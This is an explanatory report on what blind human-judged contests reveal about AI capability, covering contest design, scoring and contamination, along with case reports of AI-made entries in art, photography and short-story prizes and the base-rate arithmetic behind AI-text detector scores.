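# Blind Human-Judged Competitions as Evidence of What AI Can Do

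## What a blind contest measures when an AI system enters

People have entered the output of AI systems in many contests first held between humans, including art and photography prizes, writing awards, debates, forecasting tournaments, and programming and mathematics olympiads. Sometimes the organisers invite these entries, and sometimes the judges learn only afterwards that AI was involved, as they did when a picture made with an image generator won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. Many of these contests use blind judging, in which the judges do not know who or what made an entry. A blind win is appealing evidence about AI because the judges could neither favour the entry nor mark it down for being made by a machine. How much the win proves depends on what else the judges knew, how the scoring worked and exactly what competed.

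### Contests and benchmarks

Developers mostly measure AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules. MMLU, one of the best known, consists of thousands of multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic and professional subjects. Nobody can test a system on every input it might receive, so a benchmark serves as a sample of those inputs. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that a benchmark is a good sample only if systems that score high on it also tend to succeed outside the test.

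Each contest sets new tasks, or only a theme. Entrants compete against people who want to win, and a judge ranks the entries against one another, so the result is relative. At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for secondary-school students, roughly the top twelfth of contestants receive gold, according to *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026). The score needed for a medal therefore depends on how well the other contestants do. Many art prizes publish only a ranking, and a picture that wins one year could lose in a year with stronger entries.

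Contests also pose few tasks. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), for school students, has six problems. Epoch AI (2025), a research group that tracks AI progress, noted that the 2025 exam had one hard problem instead of the usual two, and that it was exceptionally hard. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both scored 35 out of 42 points that year, which placed their ability only somewhere in the wide gap between medium and extreme difficulty. Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that a model from the Chinese company RedNote achieved the first perfect AI score in July 2026. Because the two years' problems differ, the rise from 35 to 42 does not by itself measure how much the systems improved.

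Some researchers prefer contests to benchmarks mainly because contests supply new tasks. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, argue that contests are fairer because many teams face the same unseen task at the same time. They wrote the paper at Kaggle, which runs such competitions, so they have an interest in the conclusion. Their argument covers only contests with an objective rule for ranking entries, which excludes those decided by a juror's taste.

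### Three kinds of blindness

Judges may not know who made each entry, that some entries came from AI, or that someone is studying their judging. A contest can have any one of these kinds of blindness without the others.

Hiding who made a work protects against bias for or against a name or label. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, measured how large this bias can be. They took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one small incident in 99 ways, and had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, write a rival version of each. Then 556 people chose which version better matched the intended style. Those who judged without knowing the sources picked GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time. The share was 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% with the labels swapped. The texts were the same in all three conditions, and correct labels were enough to erase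 GPT-4's small lead.

Even when names are hidden, judges can still guess which entries AI made. Keeping them unaware that AI may be present protects against this. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test from 2024 in which a blogger asked readers which of 50 pictures a human had made. Respondents judged their own favourite to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while other respondents judged the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time. The link between favouring a picture and judging it human-made was about as strong when AI had made the favourite. The data do not show whether people liked a picture because they thought a human had made it, or thought a human had made it because they liked it. If liking depended on thinking the picture was human-made, a jury that knows AI may be present will mark down any entry it suspects is AI-made, rightly or wrongly.

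In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) asked admissions officers at an American master's programme to rate application essays and to say how likely it was that AI had written each one. The officers gave lower ratings to the essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for quality as scored by a language model. The officers' suspicions were only moderately accurate. Given one AI-written and one human-written essay chosen at random, an officer would rate the AI-written essay as more likely to be AI-written about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure depends on an AI-text detector, software that estimates whether an AI system wrote a text, because nobody knew for certain how the applicants had written their essays.

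van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues (2025), in *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence*, kept liking and guessing apart by using separate groups. They paired lesser-known works by famous painters with images in a similar style from DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator. The 127 participants who had heard nothing about AI preferred the generated images more often than chance would predict. Another 137, told that each pair contained one AI image, could pick it out somewhat better than chance. The generated images that the one group liked best tended to be those that the other group spotted most easily. An entry can thus be recognisably artificial and still win with judges who are not looking for it.

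In a Turing test, an interrogator talks to a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart, whereas a contest judge looks for the best entry, which need not be the most human one. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, found that interrogators mistook each of three suitably prompted AI systems for the human at least half the time. Passing such a test is evidence that a system can imitate a person.

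A hidden entry is an AI-made or AI-assisted work in a contest whose judges do not know that anyone used AI. A mixed contest openly admits human, AI and joint entries but does not tell judges which is which. Knowing that the entries are mixed may itself affect judgment. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues on profiles of Airbnb hosts. Readers trusted the profiles about as much when all were labelled as AI-written as when all were human-written, but they trusted the AI-labelled profiles less when the two kinds appeared together. This finding may not apply to mixed contests, where entries carry no such labels.

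Judges who don't know they are being studied won't change their behaviour because a researcher is watching. A judge in an experiment may read more slowly than usual or look for a trick. The older name for this is the Hawthorne effect, after studies of factory workers near Chicago between 1924 and 1933. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) examined 19 studies designed to measure it. According to *Interpreting Null Findings from Trials of Alcohol Brief Interventions*, the review concluded that the effect exists but that little is known about its size. It normally affects volunteers in a laboratory but not jurors at an ordinary prize.

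A 2023 experiment at the University of Reading nearly had all three. Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024), in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, submitted 63 exam scripts written by GPT-4 under invented student identities, alongside 1,134 real ones. Marking was anonymous, and the markers did not know about the project. They flagged four of the 63. The AI scripts scored on average about half a degree class higher than the students' scripts, although they did worse on the one final-year module, which had only three AI scripts. The markers were not fully blind to AI, because staff were already discussing ChatGPT and some suspected its use. Some of the students' scripts may also have been AI work.

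For *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025), researchers asked 30 leading American law reviews to let an AI model take the citation exam they give applicants, and six agreed. Where feasible, the journals graded the AI's exam blind among the human ones, but they had consented in advance, so they knew to expect one from an AI.

### Three ways of scoring

Contests in art, fiction and debate have no answer key, so a verdict records what those particular judges preferred on that occasion.

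Forecasting tournaments, such as those run by the platform Metaculus, are outcome-scored. Contestants state probabilities, and the organisers score them against what later happens, without relying on judges' opinions. The same design works in science. Sculley and colleagues describe a contest in which 1,625 teams predicted protein functions that no laboratory had yet determined, and the organisers scored the predictions months later against newly published findings.

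Programming contests score entries with tests, and mathematics contests use a mark scheme. At the IOI, a computer runs each submitted program on test cases, and the contestant earns points for every subtask whose cases the program passes, up to 600 points over six problems. The International Collegiate Programming Contest, for university teams, also counts time, adding 20 minutes for each wrong submission that precedes a correct one. Mathematical proofs need human graders, but they award points under a scheme rather than choosing the proof they like most.

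Forecasts, programs and proofs are not matters of taste, so blindness matters much less for them. They are a useful contrast because when an AI system does well on a test that a computer marks, a jury's preference for a certain style cannot explain the result.

### Model, system or human-AI team

"An AI won" can describe very different competitors, and the result applies only to the combination of model, tools and people that competed. The competitor may be a model alone, answering once. It may be a system that gives a model tools and many attempts, with some method for choosing among the results. Or it may be a human-AI team, in which a person writes the instructions, discards what fails and perhaps edits the rest.

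In 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao used the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) to illustrate his argument that the apparent ability of AI tools varies by orders of magnitude with the resources and help they receive and with how people report the results. Each IMO contestant works alone with pen and paper for four and a half hours on each of two days and may not confer with teammates. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* likened systems that generate several solutions and submit the best to several students who work separately and hand in only their strongest answer. The IMO's president said that the organisation could not validate the methods behind the AI results, including how much computing power the systems used.

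*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o1-ioi scored 213 points on the 2024 IOI problems under the official limit of 50 submissions per problem, and 362.14 with 10,000 submissions. Gold required about 360. A later model, o3, scored 395.64 within the official limit.

Even when an AI system keeps to the submission limit, it does not compete under the same conditions as a student, because the limit does not cover private attempts and a machine can make far more of them than a student has time for. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) describes a system that writes many candidate programs privately and then selects which 50 to submit. Its score rose from 332.27 with 50 candidates per subtask to 446.75 with 5,000, which was enough for gold.

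### Capability, baselines, selection and contamination

Capability means what an AI system can do under stated conditions, which is different from what one chosen output shows. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tried". One prize-worthy story in 500 attempts shows that a model can produce such a story, but not that it can write one on request. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (Jo and Wilson, 2025) adds that any score is only evidence, and that inferring capability from it requires a theory of what being capable involves. The inference also requires construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A photography prize, for example, might measure photographic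 skill or the ability to please a particular jury.

A human baseline is the measured performance of a defined group of people on the same task, such as the grades of the Reading students who sat the same exams as GPT-4. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, asks for the number of people, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them and the conditions of the test. Benchmark reports often don't meet this standard. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 of them and found that 49 gave a human baseline and only one stated a time limit for the people tested. Contests usually have published rules and a ready-made group of human rivals, but those people chose to enter or had to qualify, so they may not represent anyone else.

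A selection effect is a distortion that arises when people see only some of the attempts, entries or results. For example, if 200 people enter AI pictures in competitions and newspapers report only the two that win, readers will overrate the pictures. Selection can also happen before judging, as when van Hees and colleagues hand-picked their DALL·E 2 images to remove outliers. Scarfe and colleagues discarded none of GPT-4's answers, though their grade comparisons exclude the four scripts that markers flagged.

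Contamination occurs when an AI system is exposed, in training or during the test, to the test's answers or close copies of its tasks. A model that has read a blog post with the worked solution to an exam question may reproduce that solution without being able to solve a similar new question. Paraphrases and translations also count, as *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) stresses, and they are harder to find. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) found 27.7% of MMLU's entries in a large collection of web text used for training. Sculley and colleagues would treat a test as leaked as soon as anyone posts it online or sends it to a model over a network. New contest tasks avoid most contamination if the system competes before solutions circulate.

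The table compares the main designs. Even when judging is well blinded, losing AI entries can go unreported. A photography prize can conceal every name and still have a public record in which all the known AI entries are winners, because an entrant whose AI picture lost has little reason to announce it.

| Type of contest | Who or what judges | How blind the judging is | Whether losing AI entries count | How contamination could enter |
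|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art, photography and writing prizes with hidden entries | Jurors' opinion | Often blind to the maker; blind to AI unless jurors suspect it; normally no study under way | Rarely; most stay unknown | Entry closely copies a work the jurors do not know |
| Mixed contests | Jurors or public vote | Blind to the maker; aware of AI | Yes, if organisers publish all results | Same as above |
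| Controlled blind comparisons | Recruited readers or viewers, sometimes experts | Blind to the maker; awareness of AI varies; usually aware of a study | Yes, except outputs dropped beforehand | Model has read the human works it competes with |
| Live debates | Audience or panel opinion | Varies; the machine is often identifiable | Usually, if organisers announce the event in advance | Prepared material on a known motion |
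| Forecasting tournaments | Later events | Hardly matters | Usually, for every registered entrant | System learns the outcome before it answers, or copies other people's forecasts |
| Programming and mathematics contests | Test cases, or graders with a mark scheme | Matters little for test cases, somewhat for proofs | Yes for official entrants; developers may withhold private runs | Old problems resemble new ones; solutions appear online before the system's attempt |

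## Case reports from art and photography contests

Jason Allen, a video game designer from Pueblo, won the digital arts competition at the 2022 Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*. The picture shows classical figures in a Baroque hall looking through a round opening at a sunlit landscape. First prize was $300. The competition's guidelines did not mention AI. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Art Made With Artificial Intelligence Wins at State Fair*, they defined digital art broadly enough to cover any work that uses digital technology in its making or presentation.

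Allen spent about 80 hours on his entry. He typed descriptions into Midjourney, an image generator, which returned more than 900 pictures. He picked three, adjusted them in Photoshop, raised their resolution with another program, printed them on canvas and entered them all at $11 each. When he applied to register the winner for copyright, the US Copyright Office asked how he had used Midjourney, and he said he had entered revisions and prompts "at least 624 times" to reach the first version of the image. IP Update's *Tragic Ending* (2023) quotes this figure in its account of the Office's decision of 5 September 2023 to refuse registration. Both figures can be right, because the 624 inputs were for one picture and the 900 outputs were those from which he chose all three. The 624 is Allen's own count, given while he was seeking recognition as the picture's author, but either figure means the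 competitor was a human-AI team.

The competition's two judges told a local newspaper that they had not known AI was used, but would have given the picture first prize anyway for the story it tells and the spirit it invokes. Allen says he told fair officials about Midjourney when he delivered the work, so the officials may not have told the judges. The public learned about the AI from his social media post about the win. The judges' statement is some evidence that their verdict did not depend on believing a person had painted the picture. But they made it during a public row, when changing their minds would have meant admitting a mistake.

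The next year the fair required entrants to disclose any use of an AI generator, so the AI entries in 2023 could be counted, which is not possible in most contests. Smithsonian magazine's *Art Made With A.I. Won a State Fair Last Year* (2023) reported 55 submissions in digital arts, 19 of which involved AI. Artists who had not used AI won both the professional and the emerging divisions, and one AI work took third prize in the professional division. Allen entered again and finished outside the top three, although one of his pieces won a sponsored award. If the judges saw the disclosures, their judging was no longer blind, and Haverals and Martin's experiment suggests that a label alone can reduce support for an AI work.

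### A refused prize and a real photograph

Boris Eldagsen won the open category of the 2023 Sony World Photography Awards with an AI-generated image, *The Electrician*. He refused the prize because he thinks AI images should not compete with photographs. In his account for Orato, *Award-winning photographer Boris Eldagsen refused the Sony World Photography Award* (2024), he describes making the image as a creative process and says he entered with no expectations. He suspects that the judges, who had many pictures to review, lacked the experience to recognise a generated one. He acknowledges that the organisers dispute this, and if they are right, the image's AI origin was not hidden from them.

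Eldagsen told Scientific American in 2023 that it was "very easy to tell" the image was generated, because he had made it the previous September with what was already old technology. He said that people who worked with generators every day, as he did, could see the difference, but he expected that nobody would be able to by the end of that year. On his account, the win reflected photography judges' unfamiliarity with generated images in early 2023 as much as the quality of the image.

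In 2024, the photographer Miles Astray did the reverse, entering a real photograph in the AI category of the 1839 Awards, a photography competition, and winning a prize. The organisers disqualified him once they learned it was not AI-generated. Astray said he had wanted to prove that "human-made content has not lost its relevance", according to Hypebeast's *AI Prize Recipient Disqualified After Submitting a Real Photograph*. Neither his win nor Eldagsen's proves that one kind of image is better than the other. The two wins show that judges can mistake a picture's origin in either direction, and that they may simply trust the category it is entered in.

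### City contests and state fairs in 2026

In July 2026 two Chinese contests withdrew prizes in the same week. The first was a public photography contest in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia, where first prize had gone to a picture of three sanitation workers laughing on a bench. People online noticed that the writing on two of the workers' vests was gibberish. The city's federation of literary and art circles, which ran the contest, then confirmed that AI had generated the image. The federation revoked the award, suspended the contest, which it had held every two months, and admitted that the case had exposed shortcomings in its judging standards (Global Times, *First-prize winner in city photography contest disqualified*, 2026).

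The other was a calligraphy competition in Dongguan, southern China. Li (2026), in *AI entries stripped of contest prizes as organizers improve screening*, reports that viewers questioned the second-prize work because its characters were unusually uniform and its punctuation marks were identical, whereas handwritten marks vary. The organisers said they had confirmed that the work was AI-generated and removed it from the list of winners. Neither report names the judges, explains how the organisers confirmed the use of AI, or includes an account from the entrant, so we don't know how much work a person put into either piece.

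At the Ohio State Fair that summer, an AI-generated poster beat 37 competitors to a $1,000 prize without breaking any rules. The contest had asked for a patriotic design about the things fairgoers love. Critics on Reddit soon pointed out that the poster showed wrongly numbered racing pigs, blurred objects and the Liberty Bell, which is in Philadelphia. Axios' *Why the Ohio State Fair AI poster struck a nerve* (2026) treated the anger as a sign of wider anxiety about authenticity and trust.

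The Maryland State Fair awarded first place in its "Neon Lights" photography category to *The R.A.M.*, by Guy Alston. The rules were more open to dispute here because the category allowed entrants to "embellish" their pictures. *An AI-altered photo of a ram won a Maryland State Fair contest* (Bensimon, 2026) describes the winner as an altered photograph. The Baltimore photographer Michael Wriston thought it was not a photograph at all. Judging by the image's appearance, he argued in *An open letter to the Board of Directors* (Wriston, 2026) that it seemed to come from a text prompt and broke the contest's rules. The win is partly due to Alston's camera work if he began with a photograph, but mostly due to the generator and his choice among its outputs if he began with a prompt.

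Wriston also asked the board whether the judges had known about the AI. First prize was $11, and he found it especially troubling that someone would use AI to win so little. The small prize also affects how much the result shows about AI, since a small prize at a fair may attract few strong rivals and little scrutiny.

### Nikon Small World in Motion

Small World in Motion, Nikon's annual contest for films taken through a microscope, attracts working scientists. Andres (2026) reported in *Microscopic Universes Come Alive in Nikon's Small World in Motion Contest* that the 2026 contest drew more than 340 entries from 40 countries. The rules barred AI-generated videos and allowed Nikon to ask for the original footage. First prize went in September to Ning Xu, an optical engineer at Tsinghua University in Beijing. According to the caption, his video showed cilia, the tiny hair-like structures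 that line the airways, beating abnormally in a child with primary ciliary dyskinesia, a rare genetic disorder. Finlay and Reck (2026) called the video stunning in a CNN report, *Astonishing footage of abnormal cell movement in lungs*.

Specialists doubted the video almost at once. Robert Hirst, who has diagnosed PCD for 20 years by examining patients' cilia, said publicly that the cilia in the video looked nothing like his patients'. In their *Open letter to Nikon Small World in Motion*, Mill, Manion and colleagues (2026) explained that the airway cells that carry cilia are columns, narrow at the base and broad at the top, unlike those in the video. Real airway cilia are 6 to 7 micrometres long, somewhat shorter than the cell's nucleus, but those in the video looked about ten times as long as the apparent nuclei. Edward Phelps, a professor in Florida, noticed purple structures that "pop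 in and out of existence", according to a PetaPixel report quoted in Slashdot's *Researcher, Dartmouth Professor and Provost Face Accusations of Secretly Using AI* (2026).

Xu acknowledged using AI but said he had applied it only after filming, to distinguish and colour structures in greyscale microscope images. TechSpot's *Nikon photography contest winner loses title* (2026) reports him saying that AI had generated neither the cilia nor their movement. According to Mill and colleagues, he had also said publicly that the regions beneath the cilia were "rendered", mainly for presentation. bdnews24's *Nikon disqualifies scientific photography contest winner over generative AI use* (2026) reports that he believed he had stayed within the rules and that he cooperated with the investigation.

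Nikon at first agreed with him. Khedkar (2026), in *Nikon Disqualifies Winning Video Over AI Use After Weeks of Controversy*, quotes the company as saying that Xu had complied with the rules because he used AI to enhance microscope data and not to generate images "from scratch". On 9 October, after a second review, Nikon Small World announced that the video had broken the rules on generative AI, and moved the other finalists up. It stressed that the decision was not a judgement of Xu's intent or scientific work. Nikon declined to discuss its checks, and the greyscale footage was still not public when Mill and colleagues wrote, three days before the ruling. The ruling therefore does not establish how much of the winning video a microscope had recorded.

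The panel had expertise in microscopy. Nikon Small World's *2026 Small World in Motion Competition* (2026) lists among its judges Joe Dragavon, who directs a light-microscopy facility at the University of Colorado Boulder. But the finalists' videos ranged from a roundworm and jellyfish larvae to the leaf cells of a vine, and no small panel can know the normal anatomy of everything entrants might film. Hirst recognised the problem because he examines this particular tissue in his work.

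### How the AI use came to light

Allen, Eldagsen and Astray themselves told the public how they had made their entries. In the other cases, outsiders raised doubts after the result, usually because they saw something wrong in the picture. Viewers with a reason to look need no special training to notice garbled writing or identical commas. The entries in Hohhot and Dongguan won despite such faults, which suggests that the judges were not checking for AI. In Colorado, the judges had no rule against AI to enforce. Nikon had such a rule and vetted Xu's entry, but still gave him the prize.

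Files can also carry traces of AI use. Ian Donovan, an MD/PhD student in Texas, ran Xu's video through Google's Gemini, which reported a SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools add to their output. The watermark shows that an AI tool was used on the file, which Xu had already admitted, but not that AI made the whole image.

In April 2026, the lens maker Tokina withdrew a prize in its photography contest after Reddit users claimed the winning image was AI-generated. One user replied that the image's SynthID watermark could have come from using a Google editing tool to replace the clouds, remove an object or enlarge the picture. According to PetaPixel's *Tokina Pulls Photo Contest Winner After Reddit Claims it Was AI-Generated* (2026), the same user found a video on the photographer's YouTube page that appeared to show the same scene.

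Some of the suspicions were mistaken, and others remain unresolved. The Larimer County Farmers' Market in Colorado held a poster contest whose only rule was no AI, and several people complained that AI had made some of the entries. The organisers asked the artists for proof of how they had worked. *AI or artist?* (VandenEinde, 2026) reports that one artist showed them the carved linoleum block used to make a print. The National Wildlife Federation disqualified a prize-winning picture of an owl because it was a composite of several images, and maintained that AI was not the reason. Critics quoted in PetaPixel's *AI or a Composite?* (2026) did not believe it. The television station WDRB ran disputed photographs from the Kentucky State Fair through an AI detection tool, which flagged some ribbon winners, but the station warned that the tool can be wrong. One entrant told her critics that she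 had used two editing apps.

The public record is unrepresentative of AI entries because cases tend to surface when an image has obvious mistakes or the entrant wanted to make a point. If someone submits a flawless AI image and says nothing, it may never enter that record, even if it wins.

### What the wins establish

Where the AI use is certain, a win shows that an AI-made or AI-assisted image met one panel's standard on one occasion. Panels in several countries have now awarded such wins, which makes it hard to dismiss the Colorado result as one odd decision. A success doesn't count, though, if the jury hadn't judged the image. An AI-generated image was among the 70 finalists of the Hasselblad Masters 2026, a photography competition run by the camera maker, until the company removed it. DIY Photography's *Hasselblad Disqualifies AI image from Masters 2026 Competition, Replaces Finalist*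 reports that Hasselblad staff had chosen the finalists in an internal vote, before the jury looked at any entries.

Judges in different categories reward different things. Colorado's judges rewarded Allen's picture for its story and atmosphere, and they could stand by that choice after they learned how he had made it. A photograph of workers laughing on a bench earns part of its credit because the moment happened and the photographer caught it. The Hohhot image could earn that credit only if the judges wrongly believed the moment was real. Its success is evidence that an image generator can produce a picture that passes for a good documentary photograph, at least with judges who do not inspect it closely, but not that it can find or capture a real scene. The Nikon contest likewise rewards people for filming something difficult to capture, so whatever the AI invented in Xu's video gained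 credit for an observation that nobody had made.

These cases don't give a success rate, because most losing AI entries stay unknown. Colorado's 2023 figures come closest, with one of 19 AI entries winning third prize, but they cover one fair in one year, and entrants had to declare their use of AI. The entrants also differed in skill and used different tools. Allen won first prize one year and didn't place in the top three the next, which shows that a single win predicts little even for the same person.

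### Changes to the rules

After these controversies, some organisers required entrants to disclose AI use and others excluded AI works. Allen called Colorado's disclosure rule a "discriminatory mark" against AI works. World Press Photo, a leading photojournalism prize, decided in 2023 to accept generated images in its Open Format category, then quickly reversed the decision. Domus' *World's top photojournalism prize says no to AI-improved pictures* (2023) reported that photojournalists had argued that such images contradict the purpose of documenting real events. The San Diego County Fair now bars any work that generative AI made "either partially or completely", and its managers may ask for source files. The backlash in Maryland also led to new rules on generative AI. Other contests, such as the 1839 Awards, give AI images their own category.

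A ban on AI is hard to apply if it does not define AI use, because ordinary editing software now contains AI. Fstoppers' *Is Banning AI in Photo Contests Consistent?* (2026) points out that many contests ban AI without distinguishing between removing visual noise and generative fill, which invents part of a picture. Nikon ran into this problem when it first accepted Xu's use of AI as enhancement and then ruled against it. Mill and colleagues proposed a boundary between "transforming what was recorded and generating what was not", and asked Nikon to specify which methods entrants may use, what they must declare and what the organisers will verify before publishing a result. Nikon has promised to revisit its rules and evaluation procedures.

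Even a clear rule may be hard to enforce. Bu Xiting of the China Cultural Industry Association told Li that it is unrealistic to expect organisers to identify every AI-generated work, and recommended that entrants sign declarations of authenticity. Declarations do little to stop entrants who are willing to lie. Bans may therefore make contests less informative about AI, since they remove the entrants who would have been open about using it and leave those who hide it. Colorado's disclosure rule gives a count of AI entries, but judges who see the disclosures are no longer blind to the use of AI. An organiser could avoid this by withholding the disclosures from the judges until they have chosen the winners.

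## Case reports from writing prizes

Prose rarely contains a fault as obvious as gibberish lettering on a vest in an AI-generated image. When readers suspect that AI wrote a prize-winning story, they rely on its style, AI-text detector scores and the author's drafts, which can conflict. Three well-known literary prizes faced such disputes in 2026, and in each the accused authors denied using AI. In two older cases, from China and Japan, the authors openly described what AI had contributed.

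### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

The Commonwealth Short Story Prize is free to enter and takes unpublished stories of 2,000 to 5,000 words from adult citizens of Commonwealth countries. It drew 7,806 entries in 2026. According to the Commonwealth Foundation's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026), readers first assess the entries anonymously, over several rounds, and produce a longlist of 200. A panel of a chair and one judge from each of five regions then cuts the list to about 25, picks five regional winners and makes one of them the overall winner. The Foundation's director-general, Farook (2026), says in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* that at least seven people read each winning story.

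Only about one entry in 1,560 becomes a regional winner, so a hidden AI entry that got this far would be a much stronger result than a state fair ribbon. The organisers did not screen for AI. Farook (2026) had explained in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* that giving unpublished fiction to a detector would raise problems of consent and artistic ownership. They relied instead on the writers' word, and everyone on the shortlist had stated that they used no AI.

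On 13 May the Commonwealth Foundation named "The Serpent in the Grove", by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir, the Caribbean winner of its 2026 Short Story Prize. The story follows a poor farmer who plots to kill his wife. Sharma Taylor, the regional judge, called its language "sublime" (Commonwealth Foundation, *Commonwealth Short Story Prize 2026*, 2026). The literary magazine Granta published the story online with the other regional winners.

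Five days later the writer Nabeel Qureshi and Ethan Mollick, a University of Pennsylvania professor who studies AI, each posted that the story looked AI-generated. Pangram, a widely used detector, labelled all of it AI-generated. Literary Hub's *A prize-winning story published in Granta was (very likely) written by AI* pointed to parallel phrases, lists of three and strained similes. Other readers objected to the dashes and to sentences built on "not this, but that". Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) counted about 28 dashes in 3,385 words and replied that people wrote this way long before language models.

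Several established writers thought the story was poor regardless of who wrote it. Kevin Jared Hosein, a former regional winner, said that its metaphors served neither the characters nor the narrative. But he and other critics read the story after it was suspected of AI use, and the judges presumably read it without that suspicion. Isley and colleagues found that admissions officers gave lower ratings to essays they suspected of AI use, so the accusation may explain some of the disagreement between the critics and the judges. The critic Lina Abushouk, quoted by Global Voices, blamed literary taste, arguing that the formulas for "authentic" postcolonial fiction have become so fixed that a language model can reproduce them convincingly. On that view, the prize partly measures command of a familiar style, which a person can also learn.

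Nazir insists that the story is his own work. He wrote on LinkedIn that detectors wrongly flag highly polished human prose. He told the Observer that chronic health conditions prevent him from typing at a desk for long, so he dictates and makes few changes by keyboard. According to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026), he also said he wrote six or seven drafts, often on his phone, where he could see only a few lines at a time and refined them before moving on.

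Granta, whose editors had no part in choosing the winners, asked the chatbot Claude whether AI had generated the story. According to Sigrid Rausing, the magazine's publisher, Claude concluded that the text was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". It also picked out passages that seemed too oddly specific for a model to have written unprompted. Its opinion is weak evidence, since nobody had measured how often Claude is right about such questions. Rausing wrote that the judges might have rewarded "an instance of AI plagiarism", but that the accusations might also reflect AI bias, and that perhaps nobody would ever know.

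The Foundation spent a month reviewing the five winning stories. Its staff questioned the writers about how they had worked, examined drafts, notes and time-stamped documents, and consulted the judges. On 22 June Farook announced that the Foundation was satisfied that AI had not written any of the stories. Nazir became the overall winner on 30 June. The accusations were public by then and the judges had taken part in the review, so the final award was not blind to possible AI use, though the regional award may have been.

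Granta has since stopped publishing the prize's winners, citing editorial integrity. The Foundation stands by the result but has postponed the opening of the 2027 prize until January 2027 while it reviews its rules and judging.

The review considered evidence that is unavailable to any detector, and it is the only inquiry known to have had access to the writers' drafts. However, the Foundation was reviewing its own prize's decision, and outsiders cannot check the finding because the statement lists the kinds of evidence the Foundation saw without describing what any draft contained. Still, nobody has produced a prompt, a chat record or an admission that contradicts the finding, so the case cannot count as a confirmed AI win. Even someone convinced that AI was involved could not say which model it was, how much it wrote or how many attempts a person discarded.

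### What a detector's score means

Pangram also ran its software on every regional winner since 2012. It claims to have found strong signs of AI use in three of the five 2026 winners, including Nazir's story, and in one of the five from 2025 (Pangram, 2026). Scroll.in names the other two 2026 stories as "The Bastion's Shadow", by John Edward DeMicoli of Malta, and "Mehendi Nights", by Sharon Aruparayil of India. According to Granta, the accused writers strongly rejected the accusations. Scroll.in reports a Pangram score of 88% for "Mehendi Nights", but Pangram's own page gives that figure for the 2025 story.

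These percentages are easy to misread. To build a typical detector, a developer trains a classifier to tell texts written by people from texts written by language models. The classifier learns which patterns of wording are more common in the AI texts. It then scores new text for those patterns, and a threshold turns the score into a label. Pangram divides a document into segments, labels each one, and reports the share it labelled as AI. A score of 100% therefore means that every segment got the AI label, not that the software is certain to be right.

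A detector can label a human text as AI (a false positive) or miss an AI text (a false negative). A stricter threshold reduces false positives but lets more AI text through. Literary Hub credited Pangram with 99% accuracy, but a single accuracy figure does not show how many errors are of each kind.

Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, of the University of Chicago, measured the false positive and false negative rates of four detectors in 2025. Both rates were close to zero for Pangram, the only detector that could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without becoming worse at catching AI text. A Stanford researcher found in 2023 that many older detectors consistently mislabelled English by non-native writers, though most studies of Pangram have found no such errors, according to NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026). The Authors Guild, which represents American writers,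 still warns against accusing anyone based only on a detector's result.

Even a low false positive rate can produce many false accusations if AI entries are rare. Suppose a prize receives 8,000 stories, 80 of them (1%) written by AI, and the detector catches 95% of AI stories and wrongly flags 0.5% of human ones. It will flag 76 AI stories and about 40 of the 7,920 human ones. About 66% of flagged stories are then AI-written, so roughly one accusation in three is false. The table shows results for other assumptions.

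| Share of entries written by AI | Chance that a flagged story is AI-written, at a 0.5% false positive rate | The same chance at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66% | 16% |
| 5% | 91% | 50% |
| 20% | 98% | 83% |

Nobody knows which row applies to the Commonwealth prize. For a winning story, the relevant figure is the share of AI work among winners, which could be higher than the share among all entries if judges like AI prose, and lower if they don't.

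The prize's older winners offer a rough check on the detector's false positive rate for this kind of fiction. According to Scroll.in, Jenna Russell, a researcher at Pangram, said that no winning story from before 2025 appeared to be AI-written. ChatGPT became public in November 2022, so people almost certainly wrote the 55 or so winners from 2012 to 2022. The lack of false positives among them is encouraging, but a detector with a 5% false positive rate would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none of them. The detector may also have been trained on these stories as examples of human writing, which would make them easier to label correctly.

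Four of the ten stories from 2025 and 2026 were flagged. Even with a 5% false positive rate, independent errors would flag that many only about once in a thousand times, so something other than chance probably changed. Writers may have used AI more, but new dictation or editing software could also affect several human-written stories at once. This calculation covers the ten stories together, so it cannot establish how any one of them was written.

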